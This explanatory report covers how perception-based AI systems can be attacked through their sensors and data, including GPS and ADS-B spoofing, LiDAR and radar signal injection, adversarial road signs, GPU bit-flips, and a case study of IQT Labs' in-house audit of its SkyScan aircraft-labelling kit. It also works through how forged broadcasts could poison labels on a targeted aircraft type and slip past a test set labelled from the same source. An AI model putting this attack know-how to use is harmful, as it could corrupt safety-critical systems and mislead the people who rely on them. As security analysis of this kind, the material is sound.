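# Security attack surfaces of AI systems that combine sensor hardware and learned software

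## How an AI system built around sensors works, and where it can be attacked

Many AI systems take their input from physical sensors. A self-driving car carries cameras, laser scanners and radar, and a drone steers by satellite positioning and motion sensors. In each case, a learned model called a perception model turns the sensor data into statements about the world, such as "aircraft" or "pedestrian, 12 m ahead", and passes them to the software that decides what to do.

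An attacker can make that model give a wrong answer without breaking into the computer that runs it. A sticker on a road sign or a well-timed laser pulse can affect the model through the sensor. A system's attack surface is the set of all points where an attacker can put something into the system or change what it does. Here it includes lenses and antennas as well as network ports. A cross-layer attack enters at one layer, such as a sensor, and takes effect at another, such as a learned model.

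*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems that act physically, divides these systems into four layers. In a self-driving car, the lowest layer contains the sensors, steering and brakes. The second contains the operating system and communication links, the third contains the software for perception and planning, and the top layer contains the remote services that supply maps, training data and updates. According to the survey, failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin.

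### From the physical world to a decision

A LiDAR sensor on a car measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and outputs a cloud of 3D points. When a pulse hits a pedestrian 12 m ahead, a little of the light returns 80 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after it left. A photodetector turns that light into a weak electric current. In the simplest designs, nothing in the current shows where the light came from, and the next stage treats the light as an echo of the sensor's own pulse without checking.

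The electronics then amplify the current from the detector, compare it with a threshold and record when it crosses. They respond to voltage whatever its cause, so if a strong radio wave induces a voltage in the wiring, they may register it just as they would a signal from the detector. The electronics output a number, which is the only information the rest of the system receives about the physical event.

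Preprocessing software converts the number into a distance, adds the direction of the beam to get a point in space, and discards points that look like noise. It relies on the recorded times and on a calibration of where each sensor sits on the car. The perception model receives the whole cloud of points and outputs a list of boxes, each with a confidence score. It has learned from labelled examples what a pedestrian's cluster of points looks like, and it can return "pedestrian" for a similar cluster that no pedestrian produced. The planner treats the boxes as real objects and brakes.

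Each module relies on the previous module's output being correct, which Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) call a critical trust assumption in *SoK*, a review of 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. An error near the start can therefore end in sudden braking or a collision. Braking also changes the car's position, which changes what the LiDAR measures next. Feng and colleagues argue that because of this loop, a perception model that is harmless on its own can become hazardous once it controls machinery, since the physical motion may amplify an error before anything corrects it.

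### How the sensors measure

GPS is the American satellite positioning system; the general term, GNSS, also covers its Russian, Chinese and European counterparts. According to *How GPS Works*, a poster from the US government's coordination office for satellite positioning, 24 or more satellites circle 20,350 km above the Earth and broadcast their location and the precise time. A receiver multiplies each signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. Three distances would in principle be enough to fix a position, but the receiver's clock is not exact, and the European Space Agency explains in *How does it work?* that a fourth satellite serves to synchronise it. For each satellite,

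c × (t₂ − t₁) = d + c × b

where t₁ is the time of sending, t₂ the time of arrival on the receiver's clock, c the speed of light, d the true distance and b the clock's error. Four satellites give four equations for four unknowns: three coordinates and b. An error of one microsecond in a single travel time shifts that distance by 300 m. Clausnitzer (2024), in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), points out that civil signals are extremely weak, follow an open standard and carry no authentication, and that most devices "blindly" trust them.

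ADS-B is the unauthenticated radio broadcast in which an aircraft reports its identity and position. According to the FAA's *Ins and Outs*, aircraft broadcast once per second, so an airliner at 900 km/h travels 250 m between messages. A ground receiver reads the aircraft's position from the message instead of measuring it, and *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) notes that an adversary can fabricate messages to create false tracks or change an aircraft's identifier. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) adds that deleting messages leaves noticeable gaps in a track, while altering altitude or latitude a little at a time is much less conspicuous. Because the aircraft gets its position from GPS, false GPS signals can also make a genuine transmitter broadcast a false position.

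A camera focuses light onto a grid of pixels, each of which collects electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it. Electronics convert the charges into numbers, which form a flat image. The image contains no distances, so software has to infer them from perspective, apparent size or a second camera. Cameras are cheap and capture fine detail, but they perform poorly in low light. They can also detect some light that the human eye cannot. Khan and colleagues report that automotive cameras have filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, but strong infrared light can partly get past them, so an image may contain a pattern that no bystander can see.

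LiDAR measures distance by timing a light pulse's trip to an object and back. Light travels about 30 m in 100 nanoseconds, and the round trip is twice the object's distance, so an echo that arrives 100 nanoseconds late makes the object appear about 15 m farther away. An attacker who can make the sensor accept a false pulse and control when it arrives can therefore control the measured distance.

Automotive radar does the same job with radio waves, usually by sending a "chirp" whose frequency rises steadily. The outgoing frequency has risen by the time an echo returns, and the difference between the two frequencies gives the range. If the chirp climbs 10 megahertz every microsecond, an echo from 15 m away returns after 100 nanoseconds and differs by 1 megahertz. The object's motion also shifts the echo's frequency, which lets the radar estimate speed. Radar works better in fog and rain than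 the optical sensors do, but it produces a coarser picture.

Motion sensors measure the machine's own movement. In a typical chip-sized accelerometer, a tiny mass hangs on springs and a circuit measures how far it moves. A gyroscope uses a vibrating mass to measure rotation. Software adds up these readings to estimate position when GPS is missing, and small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.1 metres per second squared puts the estimate 5 m off after ten seconds and 180 m off after a minute. Sound at the right pitch can shake the mass and produce a signal that the circuit cannot distinguish from real movement.

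### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate, so that one sensor can compensate for another's weakness. Khan and colleagues describe two main designs. In early fusion, software uses the calibration between the LiDAR and the camera to project the LiDAR points onto the camera image, and a single model processes the combined data. In late fusion, each sensor has its own model. The software projects the LiDAR model's bounding box into the image and pairs it with the camera model's box if the two overlap by more than a set threshold.

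Fusion, often proposed as a defence against attacks on a single sensor, makes some of them harder, since a false echo with no matching shape in the image may fail the comparison. But the rule that settles disagreements between sensors is also part of the attack surface. An adversary who knows the rule may need to spoof only the sensor that the rule prioritises, or may present the same false object to both sensors. Khan and colleagues found only a handful of studies of attacks coordinated across several sensors. They attribute this partly to the cost of synchronising the signals and getting access to fusion software, which manufacturers rarely share.

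A second sensor can also supply the labels used to train a model. Attaching training labels to data by machine is called auto-labelling. SkyScan, for example, photographs aircraft and labels the pictures using the aircraft's ADS-B radio broadcasts, so any weakness in the radio channel also affects the labels.

### Three positions for an attacker

The least technical place to attack is in front of the sensor, where the attacker changes the scene and leaves the hardware alone. The camera still records the scene accurately. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2020 demonstration in which researchers subtly altered a speed-limit sign and Tesla cars sped up by 50 miles per hour. The altered sign is an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ to an input x such that the model f gives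 the wrong output for x + δ. In purely digital experiments, δ is usually too small to notice. On a real sign it can be quite visible, but it has to fit on a sticker and keep working as the car's distance and angle change.

The attacker may instead change the signal on its way to the sensor or inside it. Spoofing sends a false signal that a sensor or receiver accepts as real. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it up. The US government's Aviation Cyber Initiative, in *Best Practices for Airport GPS Disruption Resiliency*, estimates that equipment to jam GPS costs less than $100 and equipment to spoof it less than $1,000. Signal injection uses light, sound or radio waves to make a sensor's electronics report something that is not there. It can act on a part that the designers never meant to receive signals, such as a cable. For all these attacks, the attacker usually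 has to be within range and often needs a clear line of sight.

An attacker with access to the computer or its network can change the data after it leaves the sensor. Whether the attack succeeds then depends on conventional computer security, not on the physics of the sensor. In 2015 hackers remotely took over a moving Jeep Cherokee. Neupane and colleagues attribute this to a missing check on software updates, which allowed an outsider to reprogram a chip and send instructions to the steering and brakes. Data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves, often relies on the same kind of access. But if a system labels its own training pictures from radio broadcasts, an attacker can poison the data with a false broadcast, without touching a file.

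Researchers have concentrated on the first two positions. In 41 of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, the attack alters the input before any processing. Seven studies cover attacks on the processing, and six cover attacks on the fusion. Some studies fall into more than one of these groups.

Attackers can also target the hardware by causing faults in processor memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000 graphics card by rapidly accessing neighbouring rows. A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56 to 80%. The attacker in this study runs code on the same card, with error correction switched off. Error correction was the recommended defence until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, used a stronger version of the attack to gain administrator rights on a machine whose A6000 had error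 correction switched on.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the inner workings of the target, including the model's learned weights, and can calculate which change to the input will do the most damage. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and has to try inputs and watch the results, or build the attack on a similar model and hope it also works on the target. Many studies assume something in between, for instance that the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

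These assumptions matter when comparing results. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while most LiDAR and radar attacks assume white-box knowledge. A high attack success rate against a LiDAR model may therefore be weak evidence that an attacker without that knowledge would succeed. The rate also needs careful interpretation because it is the share of attempts that reach the stated goal, which may be anything from one misread frame to a crash.

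### What different kinds of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Case report | A particular system had a weakness, and its auditors could exploit it | How common the weakness is elsewhere |
| Formal analysis | What follows if the stated assumptions hold | Whether a real device satisfies them |
| Laboratory experiment | A physical effect occurs on the devices tested, at a measured rate | Whether it survives distance, movement, weather and the rest of the system |
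| Whole-system test | Whether a false reading leads to a wrong action | Whether other systems behave alike |
| Field observation | Interference happens outside the laboratory, and roughly where and how often | Often the source and the intent |
| Test of a defence | The defence stops the attacks that the testers tried | Whether it stops an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence |
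| Review or standard | What researchers have covered, or what experts recommend | Whether following the advice reduces successful attacks |

Faults and attacks can look alike in field data, so it is hard to tell whether a failure was deliberate. The Aviation Cyber Initiative lists solar flares as one cause of GPS jamming, and Feng and colleagues note that a chance reflection can produce the same LiDAR failure as an attacker's laser.

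The strongest evidence about a whole system comes from closed-loop tests, in which the system's actions change what its sensors detect next. A recording cannot show whether a car would have recovered in the following second. Simulated closed-loop tests are also limited, because common driving simulators do not model how a laser saturates a camera or how a LiDAR processes a false pulse. Only 15 of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' review include real-world testing, and none covers an attack that degrades perception gradually.

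Khan and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the problem. They pasted images of pedestrians into recorded street scenes, added clusters of LiDAR points at the same locations, and report that the combination can produce confident detections of people who were not there. This tests how fusion software handles two false inputs that agree, but not whether anyone could create those inputs at a roadside, through haze and an infrared filter and with the right timing, and they do not claim that it does.

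## A case report: the audit of SkyScan, an aircraft-labelling system

IQT Labs built the aircraft-labelling system SkyScan as a cheap way to produce training data for computer vision. The lab is part of In-Q-Tel, which McLaughlin (2020), in *Identifying Aircraft in Satellite Imagery*, describes as a venture capital firm with US government funding. The lab later audited its own system and attacked it in ten ways. At least one attack, which used false GPS signals, depended on the hardware and software together.

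### From a radio message to a labelled picture

Labelling pictures by hand is slow and expensive. In 2020 In-Q-Tel and a startup called AI.Reverie released a dataset that largely avoided this work by using synthetic images. According to McLaughlin, it combined 250 real satellite images of aircraft with more than 50,000 computer-generated ones. The software that generates a synthetic image records which aircraft it draws, so the label is correct. SkyScan collects real photographs, so its labels can be wrong.

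The original project page, *SkyScan*, describes a field kit that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and works for several hours on a battery. It produces a dataset in five steps:

1. A low-cost radio receiver picks up ADS-B broadcasts from nearby aircraft, and a decoding program extracts their contents.
2. A second program passes the decoded messages to a shared message channel, which the other programs read.
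3. The tracker calculates each aircraft's distance from the camera and selects the closest one.
4. The camera controller turns the camera towards that aircraft and takes a picture.
5. After the flight, training software uses the pictures and the broadcast identities to train one model that finds aircraft in an image and another that classifies them.

The third and fourth steps depend on simple geometry. Suppose the aircraft is E kilometres east of the camera, N kilometres north of it and H kilometres above it. For an aircraft to the north-east, the camera has to turn to

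bearing = arctan(E / N), elevation = arctan(H / √(E² + N²))

with the bearing measured clockwise from north. If the aircraft is 6 km east, 8 km north and 3 km up, its horizontal distance is 10 km, its bearing is 36.9 degrees and its elevation is 16.7 degrees. The tracker gets E, N and H by subtracting the camera's position from the aircraft's. A mistake in either position has the same effect on the aim, and the subtraction leaves no sign of which one was wrong.

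In the original design, no step before training checks whether the picture contains an aircraft, so the broadcast identity becomes the label whatever the camera captured. An ADS-B identifier also refers to an individual aircraft, not a model, so training a classifier to tell a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A321 requires looking up each identifier in a register. The register is another source of labels that an attacker could corrupt.

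IQT Labs' *SkyScan* documents a later version that follows the aircraft continuously instead of pointing at it now and then. A control loop adjusts how fast the camera turns, taking the aircraft's speed into account. According to IQT Labs' *SkyScan C2*, the module that selects the aircraft still chooses by distance from the camera, but operators can exclude aircraft that are too low, too high or hidden behind trees. The later version's list of messages also shows a detector that looks for aircraft in the pictures and sends its results to a module called the auto-orienter, which sends an orientation to the camera controller. In that case, a wrong picture could affect where the camera points next.

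### What the auditors examined

Brennen's *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* describes three audits of AI tools that IQT Labs carried out between June 2021 and January 2023. SkyScan was the third, after FakeFinder, which detects deepfake videos, and RoBERTa, a language model. The full report is IQT's *AI Assurance Audit of Skyscan*, which Chadda's *A Practitioner's Perspective* (2023) lists with a file date of May 2023.

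The auditors used the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community, a US document from 2020, as their guide. Brennen found that it had few practical instructions. For instance, it calls for organisations to reduce unwanted bias but provides no way to test for bias and no threshold for treating it as a serious risk. The lab therefore used its own method and examined each tool for ethics, bias, security and user experience.

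*IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan*, by Ashley, Brennen and colleagues, lists four main concerns about the system. The first two are the security of the hardware in the "Capture Kit" and the security of the software that turns SkyScan's data into a trained model. The third is the ethics of labelling data automatically. The fourth is whether biases in the data SkyScan collects could carry over into a classifier's conclusions.

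The fourth concern, gaps in the dataset, can arise without an attacker. SkyScan can only photograph aircraft that broadcast ADS-B and fly near the camera, and its operators may tell it to ignore anything above the clouds. The lab had already met a similar problem in FakeFinder. Brennen reports that every labelled deepfake in the training set behind FakeFinder's models was made by face-swapping, and that many of the resulting models missed other kinds of deepfake. Nobody had told the developers about this limitation in the training set. A SkyScan dataset could similarly mislead users who assumed it represented all aircraft.

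Ashley and colleagues report as a key finding that the hardware complicated the audit and enlarged the attack surface. They sorted the hardware risks into three categories (technical, mechanical and architectural) and implemented ten attacks to judge how severe the risks were. In their public summary, they don't define the categories, and they name only five of the attacks: GPS spoofing, ADS-B spoofing, model evasion, data poisoning and "Model-in-the-Middle". They also don't give results for any of the ten, including how often each attack worked and how much equipment or time it took.

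According to Brennen, two members of the team jointly designed and carried out attacks such as GPS spoofing, which was possible only because one of them had substantial hardware expertise. The lab told its auditors to assume that each tool was full of vulnerabilities and could cause real harm. Brennen argues that data scientists tend to think well of models, and that a team of people with similar backgrounds may put agreement ahead of accuracy, a problem she calls "Model Groupthink". Varied expertise is useful for auditing a system like SkyScan because a data scientist who receives a folder of labelled pictures has little reason to ask how the camera's position got into the calculation.

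### How the kit obtains its position

The original *SkyScan* page states that the tracker needs the camera's location and altitude, but doesn't say where they come from. In the later instructions, the operator finds the tripod's position in Google Maps and copies its latitude and longitude into a settings file. For the altitude, IQT Labs recommends measuring air pressure with a phone app and converting the reading on a website. The list of required equipment includes a computer, an ADS-B radio receiver and a camera, but no GPS receiver.

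In that later version, a false GPS signal at the site therefore cannot change the camera's assumed position. The auditors probably tested an earlier version, because the audit ended in January 2023 and the later instructions mention the Raspberry Pi 5, which went on sale that October. Brennen and Ashley et al. both list GPS spoofing among the attacks, but neither says which receiver the team deceived, so it is unclear whether the audited kit had its own GPS receiver.

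Entering the position by hand removes one radio signal from the attack surface but leaves a settings file in which someone can mistype or alter the position. One degree of latitude is about 111 km, so an error of 0.005 degrees makes the system place the camera 556 m north or south of its true position. The wrong latitude would look ordinary to the operator, and it would affect the camera's aim in the same way whatever the cause.

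### A small error in position and a large error in aim

Suppose the kit's assumed position is wrong by a distance e, sideways to the line between the camera and the aircraft. At a horizontal distance R, the camera turns away from the aircraft by

angle = arctan(e / R)

At 10 km, a sideways error of 524 m puts the camera's aim off by arctan(0.0524), or 3 degrees. If the camera's field of view is 6 degrees wide, a correctly aimed camera sees 3 degrees to either side of the aircraft, so this error puts the aircraft at the edge of the frame and a larger one puts it outside.

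A wider view would tolerate more, but the photographer pays for it in detail. At 10 km a 6-degree frame covers about 1,050 m of sky, and an airliner 38 m long takes up less than 4% of its width. The project's authors tested cameras with 10x and 30x zoom, and the more the operator zooms in, the smaller the error that spoils the picture. The formula gives these limits:

| Field of view | Sideways error that loses an aircraft at 5 km | At 10 km | At 20 km |
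|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 87 m | 175 m | 349 m |
| 6 degrees | 262 m | 524 m | 1,048 m |
| 20 degrees | 882 m | 1,763 m | 3,527 m |

Only the part of the position error that is sideways to the line of sight affects the calculated bearing. If the assumed position is wrong by 1 km, a camera with a 6-degree field of view will miss aircraft 10 km away in about two thirds of compass directions. It will still capture those in the remaining directions, which are roughly in line with the error. For these aircraft, the error mainly changes the calculated elevation. An aircraft 3 km up and 10 km away appears at 16.7 degrees, and moving the assumed position 524 m towards it raises the calculated angle to 17.6 degrees, which would usually keep it in the picture. An operator checking a few photographs might conclude that the system was working but had an occasional fault.

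Turning the tripod by 3 degrees does the same damage without any radio equipment. The later instructions ask the operator to level the camera and point it at true north, and every bearing the software calculates relies on that alignment. The auditors may have had this kind of attack in mind when they referred to a mechanical risk, although they do not give it as an example. A turned tripod shifts every aircraft by the same angle, whereas a false position shifts nearby objects much more than distant ones, so the same 524 m error would make a landmark 1 km away appear almost 28 degrees out of place. IQT Labs suggests pointing the camera at fixed landmarks to help level it. Repeating that check during operation would expose either problem quickly, but checking only at set-up would miss any later change.

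### Three routes to a wrong label

An attacker can corrupt SkyScan's dataset by falsifying the kit's position, forging an ADS-B message, or spoofing the GPS receiver of a real aircraft, which then broadcasts the wrong position in a genuine message. Each attack falsifies different information, so the resulting errors in the dataset also differ.

| Route | What is false | What remains true | Likely result |
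|---|---|---|---|
| False position for the kit | Where the camera stands | The aircraft's position and identity | The camera misses many aircraft, the nearest by the widest angle |
| Forged ADS-B message | The reported position, the identity or both | Where the camera stands | Empty sky, or a real aircraft with a false identity |
| Spoofed GPS on a real aircraft | The aircraft's reported position | The aircraft's identity and where the camera stands | Empty sky, or no picture |

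If the kit is given a false position, it mostly photographs empty sky. A frame 6 degrees wide and 3.4 degrees high covers about 0.1% of the visible sky. If ten other aircraft were scattered across the sky at random, a misdirected picture would have about a 1% chance of including at least one of them. The chance is higher near a busy airport, where arriving aircraft follow one another along the same path. Shifting the camera's assumed position along that path by the distance between two aircraft could bring the neighbouring aircraft into view, and the software would label it as the intended one.

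Pictures with no aircraft do limited harm if someone checks for them. SkyScan's training software includes a model that finds aircraft in images, and a dataset builder could use such a model to discard pictures in which it finds none, but this would not remove pictures of the wrong aircraft.

Forged messages give the attacker much more control. The original tracker always selects the closest aircraft, so if an attacker broadcasts a non-existent aircraft at a position closer than all the others, the camera will follow it and photograph nothing else for as long as the broadcasts last. In the later version, the forged position must also stay within the operator's limits on height and angle, which is easy for an attacker who knows or guesses them. If the forged position is just in front of a real aircraft, the camera takes a well-framed, normal-looking picture of the real aircraft, and the software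 attaches the forged identity. Comparing the broadcasts might reveal two aircraft in almost the same place, but the published design does not describe such a check.

The third route does not require an attacker to target SkyScan. FrontierSI, an Australian research organisation, reports in its white paper *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation Using ADS-B Data* (2026) that GNSS spoofing affects thousands of flights every day. It also describes aircraft that falsely appeared in Australian airspace because of spoofing thousands of kilometres away. A SkyScan kit under one of those false tracks would turn towards empty sky. A kit near the real aircraft would register it as being elsewhere and might not photograph it, and the dataset would not show that a picture was missing. Checking the aircraft's identity against a register would not help, because the identity in these broadcasts is genuine.

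The forged identity is therefore the most useful of the three routes for poisoning a classifier. The other two mainly waste camera time, though they could skew the dataset if they kept removing the same kinds of aircraft.

### From wrong labels to a misbehaving classifier

The harm done by a given number of wrong labels depends heavily on which pictures have them. A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes a dataset of 10,000 pictures, with 100 pictures of each of 100 aircraft types, and an ideal learner that gives each type its most common label.

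If a share η of the labels is wrong, and the errors are spread evenly over the other 99 types, then the correct label appears on a share 1 − η of each type's pictures and every wrong label on η/99. The correct label stays the most common as long as

1 − η > η / 99

which holds until 99% of the labels are wrong. Real models do considerably worse than this, because they have limited data and can memorise individual mistakes. But the calculation explains why scattered errors, such as those from an occasional lost aircraft, tend to weaken a classifier gradually.

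An attacker can instead concentrate the errors on one type. If the attacker relabels 51 of that type's 100 pictures as a single other type, the wrong label becomes more common than the right one, and the ideal learner misclassifies that type every time. Those 51 pictures are 0.51% of the dataset. On a correctly labelled test set with equal numbers of each type, overall accuracy falls only from 100% to 99%.

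In experiments on a real model that identifies vehicles by their sound, *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) found that poisoning a similarly small share of the training data, 0.5%, was enough for an effective targeted attack. The result held in three training runs with different random starting points, and the paper presents 0.5% as an upper bound on the minimum, so a smaller share may also work. The closeness to 0.51% is a coincidence, since that calculation depends entirely on the assumed number of types. The experiment used sound rather than photographs, and its result does not give the share that an attack on an aircraft classifier would need. In both cases, the misbehaviour can stay dormant under standard evaluation, which *Poisoned Acoustics* identifies as the danger of data poisoning.

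Brennen makes a related point about accuracy from the audit of FakeFinder, whose detectors had been the most accurate in a public competition with more than 35,000 entries. When the auditors broke down the results by group, they found that one detector wrongly flagged videos of East Asian people more than six times as often as videos of white people. The equivalent test for a classifier trained on SkyScan data would be to measure its error rate separately for every aircraft type.

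Even that test fails if its labels come from the same source as the training labels. If the attacker's forged broadcasts affect the test pictures in the same proportion as the training pictures, 51% of the test labels for the targeted type in the example above are false. The poisoned model's outputs match those false labels, so it scores 51% on that type, while a model that recognised every aircraft correctly would score 49%. This mistake is easy to make with auto-labelling, because the obvious way to get a test set is to set aside some of the pictures the system has already labelled. A smaller test set that people label by eye would avoid the problem.

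In theory, such an attack also requires little broadcasting. An airliner flying at 250 metres per second stays within 10 km of the camera for at most 80 seconds. At one picture every two seconds, a single pass yields up to 40 pictures, so two passes with forged identities could supply more than the 51 in the example. In practice, pictures from a single pass are nearly identical and would probably affect the model less than the same number of varied ones. The attacker would also have to keep the forged position close to the real aircraft throughout, and could not know which pictures the dataset's builders later discarded. Ashley and colleagues include data poisoning among their ten attacks but do not report in their summary how many labels they corrupted or how this affected the classifier.

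### Model-in-the-Middle and the easiest way in

The auditors' list includes "Model-in-the-Middle", which Ashley and colleagues call a "data science twist" on the man-in-the-middle attack. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an attacker gets between two parties who believe they are communicating directly, and reads or changes what passes between them. The auditors' summary does not specify where in SkyScan the attack took place, what role the model played or whether the attack succeeded.

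Several programs in SkyScan's design accept data from other programs without checking it. In the later version, separate programs handle the radio messages, the choice of aircraft and the camera, and they exchange data through a central message broker. IQT Labs warns that this broker has no security features enabled, to make the first installation easy, and that it is not meant for production use. Anyone who could reach the broker over the network could presumably read the aircraft positions, send false ones or override the choice of aircraft, all without an antenna. This is a weakness of the later version's default settings, and there is no public evidence that the auditors used it for Model-in-the-Middle or any other attack.

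It fits one of Brennen's broader lessons, that attackers often take the easiest way into a system and auditors should therefore examine everything needed to build, run and reach a model. Her own example comes from the RoBERTa audit. The team assumed that analysts would use the model through Jupyter Notebook, a common data-science tool, and found a previously unknown flaw in that tool. Under certain circumstances, the flaw let the team view or change files that should have been hidden, and reach the model without having to fool it.

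Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue by contrast that AI brings attack surfaces that traditional cybersecurity assessments often overlook, and that attackers increasingly aim to manipulate a system's outputs, for example by flooding them with false positives, rather than to gain privileges on a computer. The two arguments are compatible, since the first concerns how an attacker gets in and the second concerns the attacker's goal. An intruder could use SkyScan's unprotected broker, a conventional weakness, to corrupt training labels. A conventional security test might find the open broker but miss the forged broadcast, which enters through a receiver that is working as designed.

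### How far one in-house audit can be generalised

IQT Labs both developed and audited SkyScan. It lists the system under its work on edge technology, and its second theme is AI assurance, the study of risks "from the hardware/sensor at the point of collection to model performance". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of frontier AI (the most advanced general models) as rigorous verification by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The SkyScan auditors had that access but were not a third party, though the definition was written for large AI developers and is a demanding standard for a small camera project.

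The lack of independence is probably less of a problem here than usual. The lab was not selling SkyScan, so it had less reason than a vendor to play down the weaknesses. It had also told its auditors to assume the worst, and it published a summary that emphasises the weaknesses. Still, the same organisation decided which attacks to try and how to judge their severity, and people who know a design well may share its builders' assumptions.

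The choice of system limits the findings more. Chadda says the lab focuses on prototypes and proofs of concept, and lists "unclassified proxy problems" among its activities, which suggests open tasks that stand in for secret ones. A prototype with cheap parts and an unprotected message broker should be easier to attack than a system that someone depends on. The audit is good evidence that a small team with the right mix of skills could attack this system through both its hardware and its software, but it can't show how many other auto-labelling systems have the same weaknesses.

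Some of these weaknesses, however, come from the design and would remain in a carefully built system. Any system that labels pictures from unauthenticated broadcasts will accept a convincing forgery unless it compares the broadcast with something else. A better camera or a secure broker would not change that. The pointing error comes from geometry and would affect an expensive installation in the same way.

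Severity is harder to generalise, because it depends on how people use the classifier. Brennen defines risk by how likely an event is and how harmful it would be, and recommends auditing a particular use instead of a model on its own. A hobbyist's classifier can mistake one airliner for another with almost no consequences, but the same mistake could be serious in a system that alerts a military base to unfamiliar aircraft, particularly if an attacker had chosen which type it would fail to recognise.

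An outside team could still test how often the attacks work. IQT Labs archived SkyScan's code in May 2026, so it can no longer be changed but can still be read. The team would need to measure the share of forged broadcasts that produce a wrongly labelled picture. It would then need to train a classifier on those pictures and measure its error rate for the targeted aircraft type, using test labels from another source.

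## Formal analysis: how a false physical signal becomes a false model input

SkyScan's forged broadcasts worked without any fault in the receiver, but signal injection depends on flaws in the sensor itself. Several groups have modeled these flaws mathematically. Their work explains why very different sensors fail in similar ways, and why a false reading does not always cause an error in the perception model's output.

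### The sensor as a chain

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, treat a sensor as a series of components. A transducer turns a physical quantity into a voltage, an amplifier enlarges the voltage, a filter removes unwanted frequencies and a sampler converts the result into numbers. Each component has a transfer function, which gives its output for any input:

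xᵢ₊₁ = fᵢ(xᵢ, nᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the legitimate signal that arrives at component i, and nᵢ is the noise that arrives with it. Each output is the next component's input, so the final reading y depends on the original stimulus x₁ and on the noise at every stage. An attacker adds deliberate noise:

y = f(x₁, n + a′), where a′ᵢ = hᵢ(aᵢ)

The attacker sends a wave aᵢ at component i, and hᵢ describes how much of it gets in. For example, if the target is the wire between a microphone and its amplifier, hᵢ describes how well the wire acts as an accidental antenna.

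Transducers can pick up false signals through resonance. An accelerometer's mass swings most strongly at one frequency, so sound near that frequency can move it. *Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cross-field fault, because the sensor responds to a kind of signal it wasn't built to measure. In an out-of-range fault, the signal is of the right kind but too strong or at the wrong frequency, as when a microphone picks up ultrasound.

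Amplifiers have two common weaknesses, saturation and nonlinearity. An amplifier saturates because its output can't exceed the supply voltage, so it cuts off the peaks of a strong vibration. If it cuts one side more than the other, the average shifts, and in an accelerometer this steady offset looks like constant acceleration. Nonlinearity adds a small term proportional to the square of the input. When two tones pass through together, this term produces a new tone at the difference between their frequencies. Inaudible ultrasound at 40 and 41 kHz can therefore leave an audible 1 kHz tone in a recording.

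Filters weaken unwanted frequencies gradually. A simple low-pass filter with a cut-off of 500 Hz still lets through about a tenth of the amplitude of a 5,030 Hz tone. Four such filters in a row would reduce it to about a ten-thousandth, but they would also cut a genuine 500 Hz vibration to a quarter of its amplitude. A filter placed after the amplifier passes the new 1 kHz tone as normal sound and removes the ultrasound that would have revealed the attack.

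### Aliasing

A sampler measures the voltage at regular moments and records nothing in between. Suppose an accelerometer takes 1,000 samples a second while a 5,030 Hz tone shakes its mass. The tone completes 5.03 cycles between samples. The five whole cycles return it to where it started, so only the remaining 0.03 of a cycle shows up in the data. At sample number n,

sin(2π × 5,030 × n/1,000) = sin(2π × 5n + 2π × 0.03n) = sin(2π × 30 × n/1,000)

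The numbers trace a slow 30 Hz motion, an effect called aliasing. In general, a tone of frequency f sampled fₛ times a second appears at |f − k × fₛ|, where k is the whole number nearest to f/fₛ.

A real 30 Hz motion of the same size would produce identical samples, so no software can distinguish the two from these samples alone. The proof assumes evenly spaced samples, so some researchers propose varying the spacing as a defence.

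At exactly 5,000 Hz, every sample would fall at the same point in the tone's cycle, and the accelerometer would report a constant push. But this requires great precision. If its clock ran 0.01% fast, the sensor would take 1,000.1 samples a second, and the tone would appear at 0.5 Hz. The false push would reverse direction every second.

A sampler's output depends on more than the signal. *Security of Cyber-physical Systems Under Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026) also lists as inputs the clock, which sets when the sampler measures, and the reference voltage, against which it measures. A 1-volt signal reads as 50% of full scale against a 2-volt reference, but as 62.5% if interference lowers the reference to 1.6 volts. Jiang and colleagues found only a few studies that tested attacks on the reference voltage.

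### Why encryption doesn't solve the problem

*Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2019) reviews a model that separates how the circuit picks up a false signal from how the converter digitises it. An attack needs both steps to work. Circuit wiring usually picks up radio waves best at frequencies much higher than those of the useful readings. The attacker therefore typically puts the false reading on a high-frequency wave and relies on flaws in the converter, such as nonlinearity, to recover it.

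Cryptography can protect the numbers once they leave the sensor. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue that it can't authenticate the measurement itself, because the false signal enters before there is any digital data to sign. A correctly signed message can therefore contain a false reading.

Their taxonomy excludes false GPS signals and relayed LiDAR pulses, since both use a channel that the sensor is supposed to receive. Yan and colleagues do include LiDAR spoofing, but acknowledge that their model may need new steps for attacks that control when a pulse arrives. The chain model is therefore most useful for faults in electronics, and much less useful for explaining the false GPS signals in the SkyScan audit or well-timed false LiDAR echoes.

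### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

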